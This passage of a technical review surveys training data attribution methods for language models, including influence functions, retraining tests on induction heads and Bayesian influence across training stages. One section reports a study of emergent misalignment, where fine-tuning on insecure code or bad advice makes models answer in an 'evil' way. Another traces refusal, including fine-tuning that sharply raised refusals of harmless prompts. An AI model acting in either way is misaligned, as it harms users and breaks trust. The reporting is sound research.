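Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to a male subject. But a keyword search found a matching sentence every time for reflexives. The correct and incorrect sentences there often differ only in the pronoun, so searching for that word is enough. Keyword search did as well as the best influence method for questions and worse on the other properties.

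Facts gave the clearest cases of high scores for text that is only associated with the target. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Another group consisted of fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

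The queries may partly explain the poor result for facts. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after filtering, but its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 of the 3,221 facts tested, so it must have gained about 158 facts that the full model did not know. Many of the losses, like these gains, were probably accidental, because the two models saw their data in different orders and Sindlinger and colleagues had only one seed for each. No particular sentence would be responsible for an accidental loss.

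High scores seem to identify the right data most reliably when a small set of distinctive words marks the property, as with quantifiers after "there". They are less reliable when the property is a combination of common parts, because each part also adds to the score by itself. Subtracting an incorrect counterpart helps with this, and was essential for reflexives and words like "anymore", but outside a test researchers often don't have one.

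### Removing influential sentences and retraining

A sentence without the expected property could still have taught the model something. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five 67-million-parameter models, each trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their support for the model's grammatical preferences. They then excluded sentences containing the phenomenon and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

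They then trained new models without these sentences, using the same starting weights and the same order for the remaining data. For comparison, they removed random sentences of the same length and with similar word frequencies. They measured accuracy on test pairs they had not used to choose the sentences.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's sentences lowered it by 0.3. Removing sentences chosen only because they shared words with the pairs used to compute the influence scores had less effect, so the scores reflect more than shared vocabulary.

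The influential sentences often shared part of the phenomenon's structure. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this sketch" rather than "this sketches", one influential sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." This is arguably direct evidence, but the filter let it through because "products" was not on its list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the sentences by hand, so they don't know how many such cases remain.

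Removing the influential sentences also did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon, in the five cases with enough such sentences to test. Dai and colleagues chose these direct examples at random instead of by influence, so the comparison does not show that indirect evidence matters more. The largest losses tended to be on phenomena that the models had barely learned, where small changes can easily reverse a preference.

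Even so, this result supports influence functions much more strongly than Bae's results on single examples would suggest. Bae and colleagues tested whether scores predict the small effect of removing one random example, while Dai and colleagues tested only whether the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences matter more as a group than others do. Errors in individual scores can largely cancel in a group that size. Dai and colleagues note that their test does not show whether scores predict the size of an effect. The test took 270 training runs and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even with such small models.

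### When methods disagree

The choice of method would matter less if different methods ranked the training data in the same way. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, built from seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. For each model, every method ranked the same 1,000 documents from that model's fine-tuning data.

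Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on text embeddings. More surprisingly, rankings from gradient methods that use the inverse Hessian had almost no correlation with rankings from those that don't. However, a simple rule could often predict from one method's scores which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking.

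Their rule allows another explanation, because they fitted it separately for each query and it could reverse the order of the scores. A method that ranked the documents exactly backwards would therefore count as perfectly predictable. If the order matched for some queries and was reversed for others, the correlations would average close to zero while predictability stayed high. Someone looking for the most helpful documents would then get very different answers from the two methods.

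Small choices in applying one method can also change its rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying the K-FAC family of approximations to the same model. Adding the eigenvalue correction hardly changed the ranking, with correlations of at least 0.97. Processing queries in batches, as Grosse and colleagues had done, produced rankings that correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other two ways. Yet with batching, the share of top-ten sentences with the right property was at most 6 percentage points below the best alternative. Two rankings can differ in most places and still be about equally good at finding relevant text, so disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong.

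Schoenegger and Roth did not compare any ranking with the results of retraining, which is the only way to test one. This comparison is harder to set up for induction than for grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues required properties that occur in specific examples and that a filter can remove, but the repetition that induction relies on occurs in almost all text.

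## Can a circuit itself be traced to the training examples that built it?

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* to find the training samples that most strengthen a chosen attention head. They then retrained small models without those samples, or with extra copies of them, to see whether the head formed later or sooner.

### An influence score for one head

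Chen and colleagues make two changes to the influence formula. They replace the loss on a query with a probe, which is a number that measures how well the head does its job. They also restrict the gradients and the curvature to the head's own weights. The score of a training sample z is

I(z) = −∇L(z) · H⁻¹ ∇f

where L is the loss, f is the probe and H is the curvature, which they approximate with EK-FAC. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight in training would strengthen the head.

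Suppose a head has only two weights, with curvatures of 4 and 1. The probe's gradient is (1, 1), so raising either weight improves the head equally. Sample A has a loss gradient of (−2, 0), so training on it raises the first weight. Sample B has a gradient of (0, −1), so training on it raises the second. Their scores are

I(A) = −(−2 × 1)/4 = 0.5  and  I(B) = −(−1 × 1)/1 = 1

B matters more although its gradient is half as large, because the curvature along its weight is only a quarter as strong.

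For induction heads, the probe uses repeated blocks of random tokens and measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token. For previous-token heads, it measures the average attention to the preceding token in random text. The induction probe therefore covers copying as well as attention. When Chen and colleagues tried a probe that covered only attention, the samples it selected had a weaker effect in retraining.

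Scoring a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers searched only the period when the head was forming. This window began when the head's prefix-matching score rose above about 0.1 and ended when it reached 0.4 or 0.5. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the window covered steps 1,000 to 1,999, roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens into training, and the researchers scored all 1,024,000 samples in it. In three larger Pythia models, with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, the window started at step 0 and ended after 800 to 1,200 steps.

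Using the formula at this stage changes what the scores mean. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influence scores would too. In the window, the positive scores outweighed the negative ones, as expected while the head is still forming. A score therefore seems best read as how strongly a sample pushes on the head at that point in training, adjusted for curvature, and measuring the combined effect of these pushes requires retraining.

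### Removing and repeating the top samples

Chen and colleagues retrained the four models with the original Pythia settings, data order and random seed. To delete a sample, they ignored its gradient. To repeat samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step, which for Pythia 14M was step 900, shortly before the window began. They describe both interventions as covering at most 10 percent of the samples, but they repeated 100,000 of 819,200 samples, or 12 percent, for the induction head in the 160M model.

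Deleting the top samples delayed or weakened the head's formation, while deleting random samples had almost no effect. Repeating the top samples made the head form sooner than repeating random ones did. The comparison with random samples is needed because extra copies of any sample give the model more training. For Pythia 14M, the 100,000 extra samples add about 98 steps. These results held for induction heads and previous-token heads in all four models.

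In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dropped soon after the researchers added the copies. They interpret the drop as a sign that the heads formed faster, because the score of the 14M model's head also fluctuates after its peak in ordinary training. That is plausible, but they show the longer ordinary run only for the 14M model.

The ranking appears to find more than repeated phrases, which a word count could also find. Chen and colleagues added other samples with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, matched for subject area and predictability, and these had a weaker effect than the top-ranked samples. The ranking also stayed much the same when they repeated the attribution with different random seeds.

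They also checked that the head was helping to predict tokens. On sequences of the form A B C … A B, they switched off the 14M model's induction head at successive checkpoints and measured how far the logit of C fell. The runs with deleted, repeated and unchanged data ranked in the same order on this measure as on prefix matching.

### Colour settings, LaTeX and junk

The samples with the highest scores were extremely repetitive. One was an XML file of colour settings in which long strings of encoded characters recurred with small changes. Others came from program code, database records and LaTeX documents. One sample was meaningless text that repeated "Aczg", which a developer might well discard when cleaning a corpus.

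These samples fit Aoyama and colleagues' finding that repetition has to be reliable as well as frequent. Once the model has matched the start of a long encoded string, it can copy many tokens in a row and nearly always be right, which is rarely possible in ordinary prose.

Chen and colleagues also compared the top samples for three induction heads in Pythia 14M with those for three other heads. The induction heads shared many top samples with one another but far fewer with the other heads. When the researchers scored one induction head's 100,000 best samples for every head in the model, most non-induction heads got scores about ten times lower than the induction heads. Retraining with samples chosen for one induction head also changed the other induction heads.

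The method therefore seems to find text that favours induction in general. This helps explain why the model learned induction, but it cannot explain why one particular head came to perform it instead of its neighbour. The starting weights may determine which head does, as Varma and colleagues suggest they determine the frequencies in the modular-addition circuit.

In the 160M model, the same kind of intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. In the 14M model, most heads moved in the same direction, and none changed by more than about 0.1. Measuring a single head in a larger model could therefore mislead researchers about how well the whole model performs induction. The turnover of heads in Xu's measurements created the same problem.

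For OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored training samples but did not retrain the models. The highest-scoring samples included alphabetical word lists ("embassy embattled embedded"), numbered episode titles and a table of monthly figures. These samples suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to repeated structure as well as repeated tokens. But the evidence is a handful of examples, and OLMo 2 was trained on different text from Pythia, so model size is not the only difference.

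Checking the scores requires retraining the model, and the compute this takes limits the method to small models. Computing the scores takes less, at 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia 14M and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter model, about 33 times as much for 500 times as many parameters.

### A simultaneous change in in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured how the same interventions affected in-context learning, using Wikipedia text and almost the same score as Olsson and colleagues. In-context learning got worse when they delayed the induction heads by deleting samples, and improved when they strengthened the heads by repeating samples. They call this direct causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads underlie in-context learning.

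The experiment shows that the selected data affect both induction heads and in-context learning. But the researchers changed the data, not the heads, and highly repetitive text could train any mechanism that uses context. Deleting that text might reduce in-context learning even if induction heads contributed nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause remains possible. One way to rule this out would be to delete the samples while using clamping to supply the heads' normal function.

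Ablation tests the heads more directly, but only after they have formed. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites experiments by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small share of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32 percent on abstract pattern tasks. The two kinds of experiment have different weaknesses, so together they make a stronger case than either alone.

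### Artificial text with the same structure

If repetitive structure is what matters, text written by a program should work too. Chen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to describe the structure of the 2,000 top samples for Pythia 14M as templates, without regard to subject matter. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs that filled the roughly 900 distinct templates with new content, and the researchers added the resulting text to the training data of all four models.

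| Model | Artificial samples added | Induction score without them | Induction score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains are between 0.048 and 0.053 in every model, or roughly 10 to 16 percent. The researchers measured them at the end of the training interval, so they show that the heads grew faster, but not that the heads ended up better. In the 160M model, the model's own templates raised the score only to 0.521, and templates from the 14M model worked better. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures help models of different sizes. But they give no range across repeated runs, so the gap between the two sets of templates could be due to chance.

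In further runs with the 14M model, they varied the number of added samples. Up to 50,000, artificial samples worked better than the top natural ones, perhaps because every artificial sample has the desired structure. At 100,000, the natural samples worked better, and the researchers suggest this was because the limited number of templates made the artificial text too uniform. Natural samples worked better when spread over 500 steps than when inserted all at once, but for artificial samples the better schedule depended on how many were added.

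Chen and colleagues found that learning induction faster caused no clear loss in general language modelling or factual recall in three of the Pythia models.

### Is there a smallest responsible set?

Models trained without the top samples eventually reached similar induction scores, so the samples were necessary only for the head to form on schedule. Chen and colleagues describe them as "necessary for circuit development", but their claim in the lay summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that they controlled the circuits' "emergence rate" describes the result better.

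The researchers favour an explanation they call steady accumulation, in which the whole training set pushes the model towards induction and the top samples push harder. High-scoring samples were spread evenly across the window, with no cluster just before the score rose. The researchers also replaced the top samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top samples from earlier, nearby or later in training. All of these replacements worked better than random ones, by more than three standard errors. Steady accumulation fits the explanation that circuits form suddenly because their parts are multiplied together, which can turn a constant push into an abrupt rise.

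Influence was nevertheless concentrated. In the 14M model, the top 10 percent of samples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Concentration and steady accumulation can both occur, as a simple invented example shows.

A hypothetical training run has 1,000 samples in random order. Each of 100 strong samples contributes 5 units towards a circuit, and the other 900 contribute a combined 500 units. The circuit forms once the contributions so far add up to 300 units.

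| Samples removed | Units available | Point at which the circuit forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30% of the way through the run |
| 100 at random | about 900 | 33% |
| The 100 strong samples | 500 | 60% |

Removing the strong samples doubles the time the circuit takes to form but doesn't prevent it from forming. Preventing it would require removing more than 700 units, which means at least 461 samples (all the strong ones and any 361 of the rest). Any 60 strong samples are enough to produce it. The smallest set whose removal prevents the circuit is therefore much larger than the smallest set that produces it, and neither set is unique, so no particular group of examples could be identified as the circuit's origin.

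In real training, the contributions of samples don't simply add up. A sample that improves copying may do little until the model can find the right token to copy. The order of the samples could therefore change how much each one contributes, and so which sets are smallest.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ignored the gradients of a random 95 percent of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose. They take this as further evidence against a small set of samples being responsible. But a random 5 percent contains the same mix of strong and weak samples as the full data, so the average gradient points in roughly the same direction and mainly gets noisier. Adam's adaptive step sizes would also partly make up for the smaller total gradient. The result shows that the score can rise with fewer samples per step, but not that it can rise without the strong ones.

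It would be more informative to remove increasing shares of the data, starting with the highest-scoring examples, until induction heads no longer formed. Chen and colleagues stopped at about 10 percent. The result would depend on what counts as the circuit. In the 160M model, if removing examples stopped one head from forming, another head might perform induction instead, so the examples responsible for that head are not necessarily responsible for induction.

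Their scores also miss some of the data that may have helped build the circuit. The formula treats the rest of the network as fixed, so it misses samples that help an induction head by improving the previous-token head that feeds it. They considered adding up influence along the whole path, but the total would not separate a sample's direct effect on the previous-token head from its indirect effect on the induction head. For Pythia 14M, the search also excluded the first 1,000 steps, when text may already have been building the earlier parts of the circuit. Retraining measures the full effect of removing the chosen samples, including indirect effects, but it cannot reveal important samples that the search missed.

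It is more plausible that a small set of training examples is responsible for something like a memorised fact, which appears in only a few documents. For induction, different sets of repetitive text seem largely interchangeable, so it probably makes more sense to attribute the circuit to how often and how reliably text repeats across the corpus than to any list of documents.

### Tracing a concept when the circuit is unknown

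Mechanistic Data Attribution requires a component whose function researchers understand well enough to write a probe for. No such component is known for many behaviours, including some that matter for safety. One alternative is to trace a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics or styles. Chen and colleagues traced two features in Pythia 70M, and the top samples for one were full of LaTeX.

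Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, developed a similar idea in more detail. They represent a concept as a direction v in the model's internal state at one layer. The direction can come from an SAE feature or from a simple classifier. They then replace the loss in the influence formula with

f(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the internal state on a test prompt x. The score estimates how much a training example would strengthen the concept in the model's response to that prompt.

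They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in other situations too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained. A language model then rated the retrained models' answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

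Removing the top-ranked examples made the models less evil, and training only on those examples made them more evil. Training on all the insecure code gave a score of about 1, while training on a highly ranked subset gave one about ten times higher. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The two methods' rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the datasets.

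The rankings differ, for example, on a test prompt about getting revenge. The model's answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions picked out training text on legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence picked out text on slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which is more closely related to the trait.

Kowal and colleagues also tried two shortcuts that need no gradients. Their vector filter scores a training example by how strongly the concept is present in the model's internal state as it processes the example. The projection difference takes this score and subtracts the score for the response the model would have generated itself. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to estimate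 the curvature.

The shortcuts often worked about as well as the slower methods. The vector filter worked best on OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent that the filter ranked safest gave the same test score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

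However, the vector filter finds text that *resembles* the concept, which may not be the text that produces it. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where wrong sums can produce the evil concept without looking evil. Concept Influence comes closer to tracing a concept's origins because it estimates an effect of training. But it targets a direction rather than a circuit, so it can indicate which data strengthened a concept, but not which components of the model use that concept or how.

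### Tracing the rules behind refusal

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to trace how a model *uses* its concepts when it decides whether to refuse a request. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected 75 SAE features that differed in strength between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from these features:

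W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the strength of each feature on each prompt, Y holds the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", and λ keeps the weights small. Each entry in W shows how strongly one feature counts for or against refusal. The researchers call W a symbolic policy.

To score a fine-tuning example, they take one training step on it and estimate how W changes. W can change through X, if the features respond differently to the same prompts, or through Y, if the model becomes more or less likely to refuse. With one feature, one prompt and invented values of X = 2, Y = −5 and λ = 1, the weight is −10/5 = −2. Raising Y to −4.5, which makes refusal more likely, changes the weight to −1.8. Raising X to 2.2 instead gives −1.88, because a stronger feature needs less weight to produce the same Y.

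The researchers scored 200 fine-tuning examples. Half paired a harmful prompt with a refusal, and the other half paired a harmless prompt with a helpful answer. Many examples affected features that had little to do with their content. Training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also strengthened the link between descriptions of religious and ethnic groups and refusal, and the link between questions about copyright and compliance.

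These scores apply to the formula, which is only a rough description of the model. On a mix of new harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted refusal correctly 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of new harmful prompts, at 63.9 percent compared with 50 percent. An example that affects refusal only through something other than the 75 features would not show up in the scores.

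Habibi and colleagues then removed examples that seemed to affect the wrong features and fine-tuned the model again. In one version they selected these examples with a numerical rule, and in the other a person reviewed the flagged examples and decided which to remove. The table gives results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with another language model judging the answers. The refusal counts are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

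| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Removal by numerical rule | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Human review gave the largest improvement over fine-tuning on all 200 examples, 4.5 percentage points, but that is only nine prompts. The numerical rule, which comes closer to testing the scores alone, improved accuracy by one prompt. The researchers used one random seed and did not compare against removing random examples. Removing the examples also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers in the fine-tuning data, which could have made the model less likely to refuse harmless prompts even if the scores had not identified the right examples.

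## Does a training example matter equally at every stage of training?

An influence function scores every training example at one set of weights, usually those of the finished model. Two copies of a document therefore get the same score even if one appears near the start of training and the other near the end, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured influence at many checkpoints instead. They found that an example can help a model learn something at one stage of training and hinder that learning at a later one.

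### Influence as a covariance

Their measure is the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to single checkpoints. The classical formula asks how the best weights would move if one example counted for more. The BIF considers a whole distribution of weight settings around a checkpoint w*, much like the one researchers sample to estimate the local learning coefficient:

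p(w) ∝ exp(−Σ β_i ℓ_i(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, β_i is the weight given to that example (normally 1), and γ holds the settings near the checkpoint. Raising β_i slightly makes settings with a high loss on example i less likely. If those settings also tend to have a high loss on example j, the average loss on j falls too. The rate of change is

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

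Suppose there are three equally likely settings, with losses of 1, 2 and 3 on example i and 2, 3 and 4 on example j. The covariance is 2/3, so raising β_i by 0.1 lowers the average loss on j by about 0.067. A negative BIF therefore means i helps the model predict j, and a positive one means i makes that prediction worse. Chen and colleagues used the opposite sign, so helpful samples have positive scores.

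To estimate the BIF, researchers run a sampler from the checkpoint, record both losses at each step and calculate their covariance. They don't need to invert the Hessian because the samples reflect the curvature, spreading far along flat directions and only a little along steep ones. Kreer and colleagues show that when the loss has a proper minimum, the leading term of the BIF is the classical influence formula. The BIF is also defined where the Hessian has no inverse and at checkpoints that are not minima, so researchers can track it through training.

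A language model computes a separate loss for every token, so one sampling run gives the influence between every pair of tokens. But on large datasets the method takes more compute than EK-FAC, because it computes the loss on every example at every sampling step. Kreer and colleagues warn that nobody has a rigorous way to choose γ or the sampler's temperature, although both partly determine what the BIF measures.

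### What should happen at a transition

Singular learning theory describes some changes during learning as a switch from one region of weights, or phase, to another. Call the old phase U and the new one V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. During the switch the distribution covers both, and the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) = [π_U Cov_U + π_V Cov_V] + π_U π_V d_i d_j

Cov_U and Cov_V are the covariances within each phase, and their weighted average is the within-phase part. The between-phase part depends on d_i and d_j, the differences in average loss on examples i and j between the two phases. Even if the two losses are unrelated within each phase, moving from one phase to the other changes both together.

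If d_i is 3 and d_j is 2, the between-phase part is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5 when the phases are equally likely. It falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.54 when one phase has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The table adds an invented within-phase covariance of −0.5 in both phases.

| Probability of U and V | Between-phase part | Total covariance | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 (hurts) |
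| 90% and 10% | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 (helps) |
| 10% and 90% | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 (hurts) |

Lee and colleagues predict from this that influence can change sign, either temporarily, as in the table, or permanently if the within-phase covariances differ between the two phases. They also predict that influence can peak in the middle of a transition, and that the peak should be highest for the examples whose losses the transition changes most. They suggest using these peaks to find unknown transitions, though changes in the within-phase part can hide a peak.

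### When "dog" stops helping "sparrow"

Lee and colleagues tested the predictions on a network small enough to analyse exactly. It had two layers with no nonlinearity between them, and it learned which of 15 features each of eight objects has. The objects form a hierarchy that divides first into plants and animals, then into groups such as mammals and birds, and then into species such as dog and cat.

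Because the two layers multiply, the network learns each distinction along the same kind of S-shaped curve as a circuit with two parts. A distinction of strength s in the data, starting from strength g in the network, is half learned at time

t = ln(s/g − 1) / 2s

With g = 0.001, invented strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give times of 1.0, 1.9 and 3.5. The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the data.

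This order explains how influence can reverse. Training on dog helps with sparrow while the network is learning to separate animals from plants, because both are animals. It hurts once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, because the two must now be told apart. The BIF from dog to sparrow followed this pattern, and its harmful peak came as the network began to tell mammals from birds.

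They then trained the network again without dog and compared its loss on the other objects with the original network's throughout training. The leave-one-out results followed a similar pattern. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they plotted the sampler settings that correlated best with leave-one-out. An exact calculation from the network's learning equations is better support, since it gave the same pattern without a sampler. The damped classical formula also gave results that changed over time when applied at each checkpoint. Influence therefore appears static largely because it is measured only once.

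In another check, they removed dog for just 100 epochs (passes through the data), starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it harmed the learning of cat most at around epoch 3,000 and helped most at around epoch 6,000, close to when the measured influence was most extreme. For sparrow, the critical period came earlier. They added up the change in loss only during the 100 epochs, so the experiment shows when dog has its strongest immediate effect but not how long that effect lasts.

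### Repeated tokens and brackets in Pythia

In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens by their role in the text, with classes for parts of words, opening and closing delimiters such as brackets, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if the same pair of tokens appeared earlier in the text. They averaged the BIF, rescaled as a correlation, between classes and left out pairs of identical tokens.

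Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training. This soon reversed, and they increasingly hurt each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Within a single bracket type, however, opening and closing brackets later came to help each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

The influence of induction tokens on one another began to strengthen at about step 128, or 0.27 billion tokens, and kept growing until about step 30,000, after which it weakened. Lee and colleagues interpret the early rise as the beginning of the induction circuit, but Chen and colleagues saw an induction head form in this model much later, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The early rise could instead reflect the model learning which words often go together, since common word pairs are more likely than rare ones to recur in a text.

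A follow-up experiment avoids this problem. It used a new training run with a checkpoint every 100 steps and measured influence on sequences of random tokens repeated once. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The heads' induction scores began to rise at about the same time or slightly before. The BIF detected the circuit without any information about individual heads, but no earlier than the induction scores did.

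### Extra weight at different times

To test whether timing affects the circuit itself, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on the Pile for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. The runs used the same starting weights and data order and differed only in when the window occurred. The paper mentions five such runs but lists six windows.

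| Steps with extra weight | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Induction heads formed at about step 7,000 |
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Heads formed late or never became stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | Similar timing, but the score stayed high for longer after its peak |
| 3,000–3,500 | Heads formed sooner |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | The induction score shot up during the window |

In the later windows, the heads formed as early as step 5,000, about 30 percent sooner than without extra weight. The multiplicative picture of circuit formation explains why extra weight early in training might do little, but not why it would delay the heads. Perhaps, before the circuit exists, the model can get better at predicting repeated tokens only by memorising particular pairs, which takes it in a less useful direction.

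Lee and colleagues had predicted the order of these results from the BIF in the run without extra weight. In that run, the amount that induction tokens helped one another grew slowly until about step 2,000 and then quickly. But the windows run from early to late, so any quantity that rises steadily over those steps, including the step number, would have predicted the same order. The experiment also had only one run for each window, and no run with extra weight on randomly chosen tokens. It is much stronger evidence that timing matters than that the BIF is a good way to choose when to add the weight.

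### Where a sample was found and when the model uses it

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that influential samples are spread evenly across the period when induction heads form and can be swapped between parts of that period.

Chen and colleagues varied where in the corpus their samples came from, while Lee and colleagues varied when the same text received extra weight. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on all the samples during the same 100 steps, so a repetitive XML file from step 1,050 can have the same effect at step 1,450 as one that was originally there. Pythia's training text is shuffled, so every stretch should contain about the same mix of repetitive files. Repetitive text can therefore be equally common throughout the corpus and still have a much larger effect at some steps than at others.

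The timing result counts against a strict version of what Chen and colleagues call steady accumulation. If every repetitive sample added a fixed amount towards a threshold, extra weight in the first 500 steps would bring the circuit forward as much as extra weight later. In the 3-million-parameter model, the extra early weight delayed the circuit instead. A better version would let the size, and even the direction, of a sample's contribution depend on what the model has already learned. The sample-swapping experiment can't distinguish between these versions because it made all the replacements in the same steps.

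In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift for arithmetic. They trained a 152-million-parameter model on web text and artificial arithmetic, then tested it on 200 problems that combined operations in an order absent from training. They measured the influence of training samples over 100 steps at four stages, when the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the problems. Before the skill appeared, fully worked examples were the most over-represented type among the most helpful samples. As it appeared, isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" reached their highest share of those samples.

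Both kinds of text were about equally over-represented among the most *harmful* samples, so their high scores show that the model was sensitive to them at that stage, not that they helped on balance. The pattern for each kind of text was repeatable across runs with different seeds, but the rankings of individual samples had almost no correlation between those runs. This suggests that the early importance of worked examples as a group may be a general finding, while the timing for any particular example is specific to one run.

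### What lasts, and what cancels out

A training example's effect on how quickly a circuit forms is separate from its effect on the finished model. Wang, Song and colleagues estimated how removing one example from a single training step would change the final model. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1 percent of the Pile, the average effect was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end.

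They attribute the early peak to the large gradients at the start of training, which effectively set the model's initial weights. The later rise occurs because later examples replace the effects of similar earlier ones. A document about quantum computing has less lasting influence if many more on the subject follow it. Induction is an extreme case because repetitive text appears throughout training. A sample could therefore make an induction head form many steps earlier and still have almost no effect on the final model, much as Chen and colleagues' models eventually recovered from losing the top samples.

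The same change of sign creates a problem for methods that add up an example's influence along the training path. If an example lowers the loss on a query by 3 units at one stage and raises it by 3 units at another, its total is zero, the same as for an example that never had any effect. Lee and colleagues accept that this total may be a correct estimate of the example's net effect. But to explain how a circuit formed, one would want to know about the initial decrease even if later training cancelled it.

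Totals over a whole run can also fail for numerical reasons. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used the unrolling method MAGIC on an 86-million-parameter model, the quantity it tracks grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4 percent multiplies a number by more than 10⁵². Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can only handle numbers up to about 10³⁸, so 45 percent of the scores overflowed. When the researchers capped the growth, the scores correlated at only about 0.2 with the results of removing data and retraining. For the four 100-step stages in the larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

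A training example's attribution score at one stage of training may not apply at the next. Text that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that was useless earlier may become useful. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the value of a change in the data for a given checkpoint, mix of training text and amount of remaining training.

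### The Bayesian model and the optimiser

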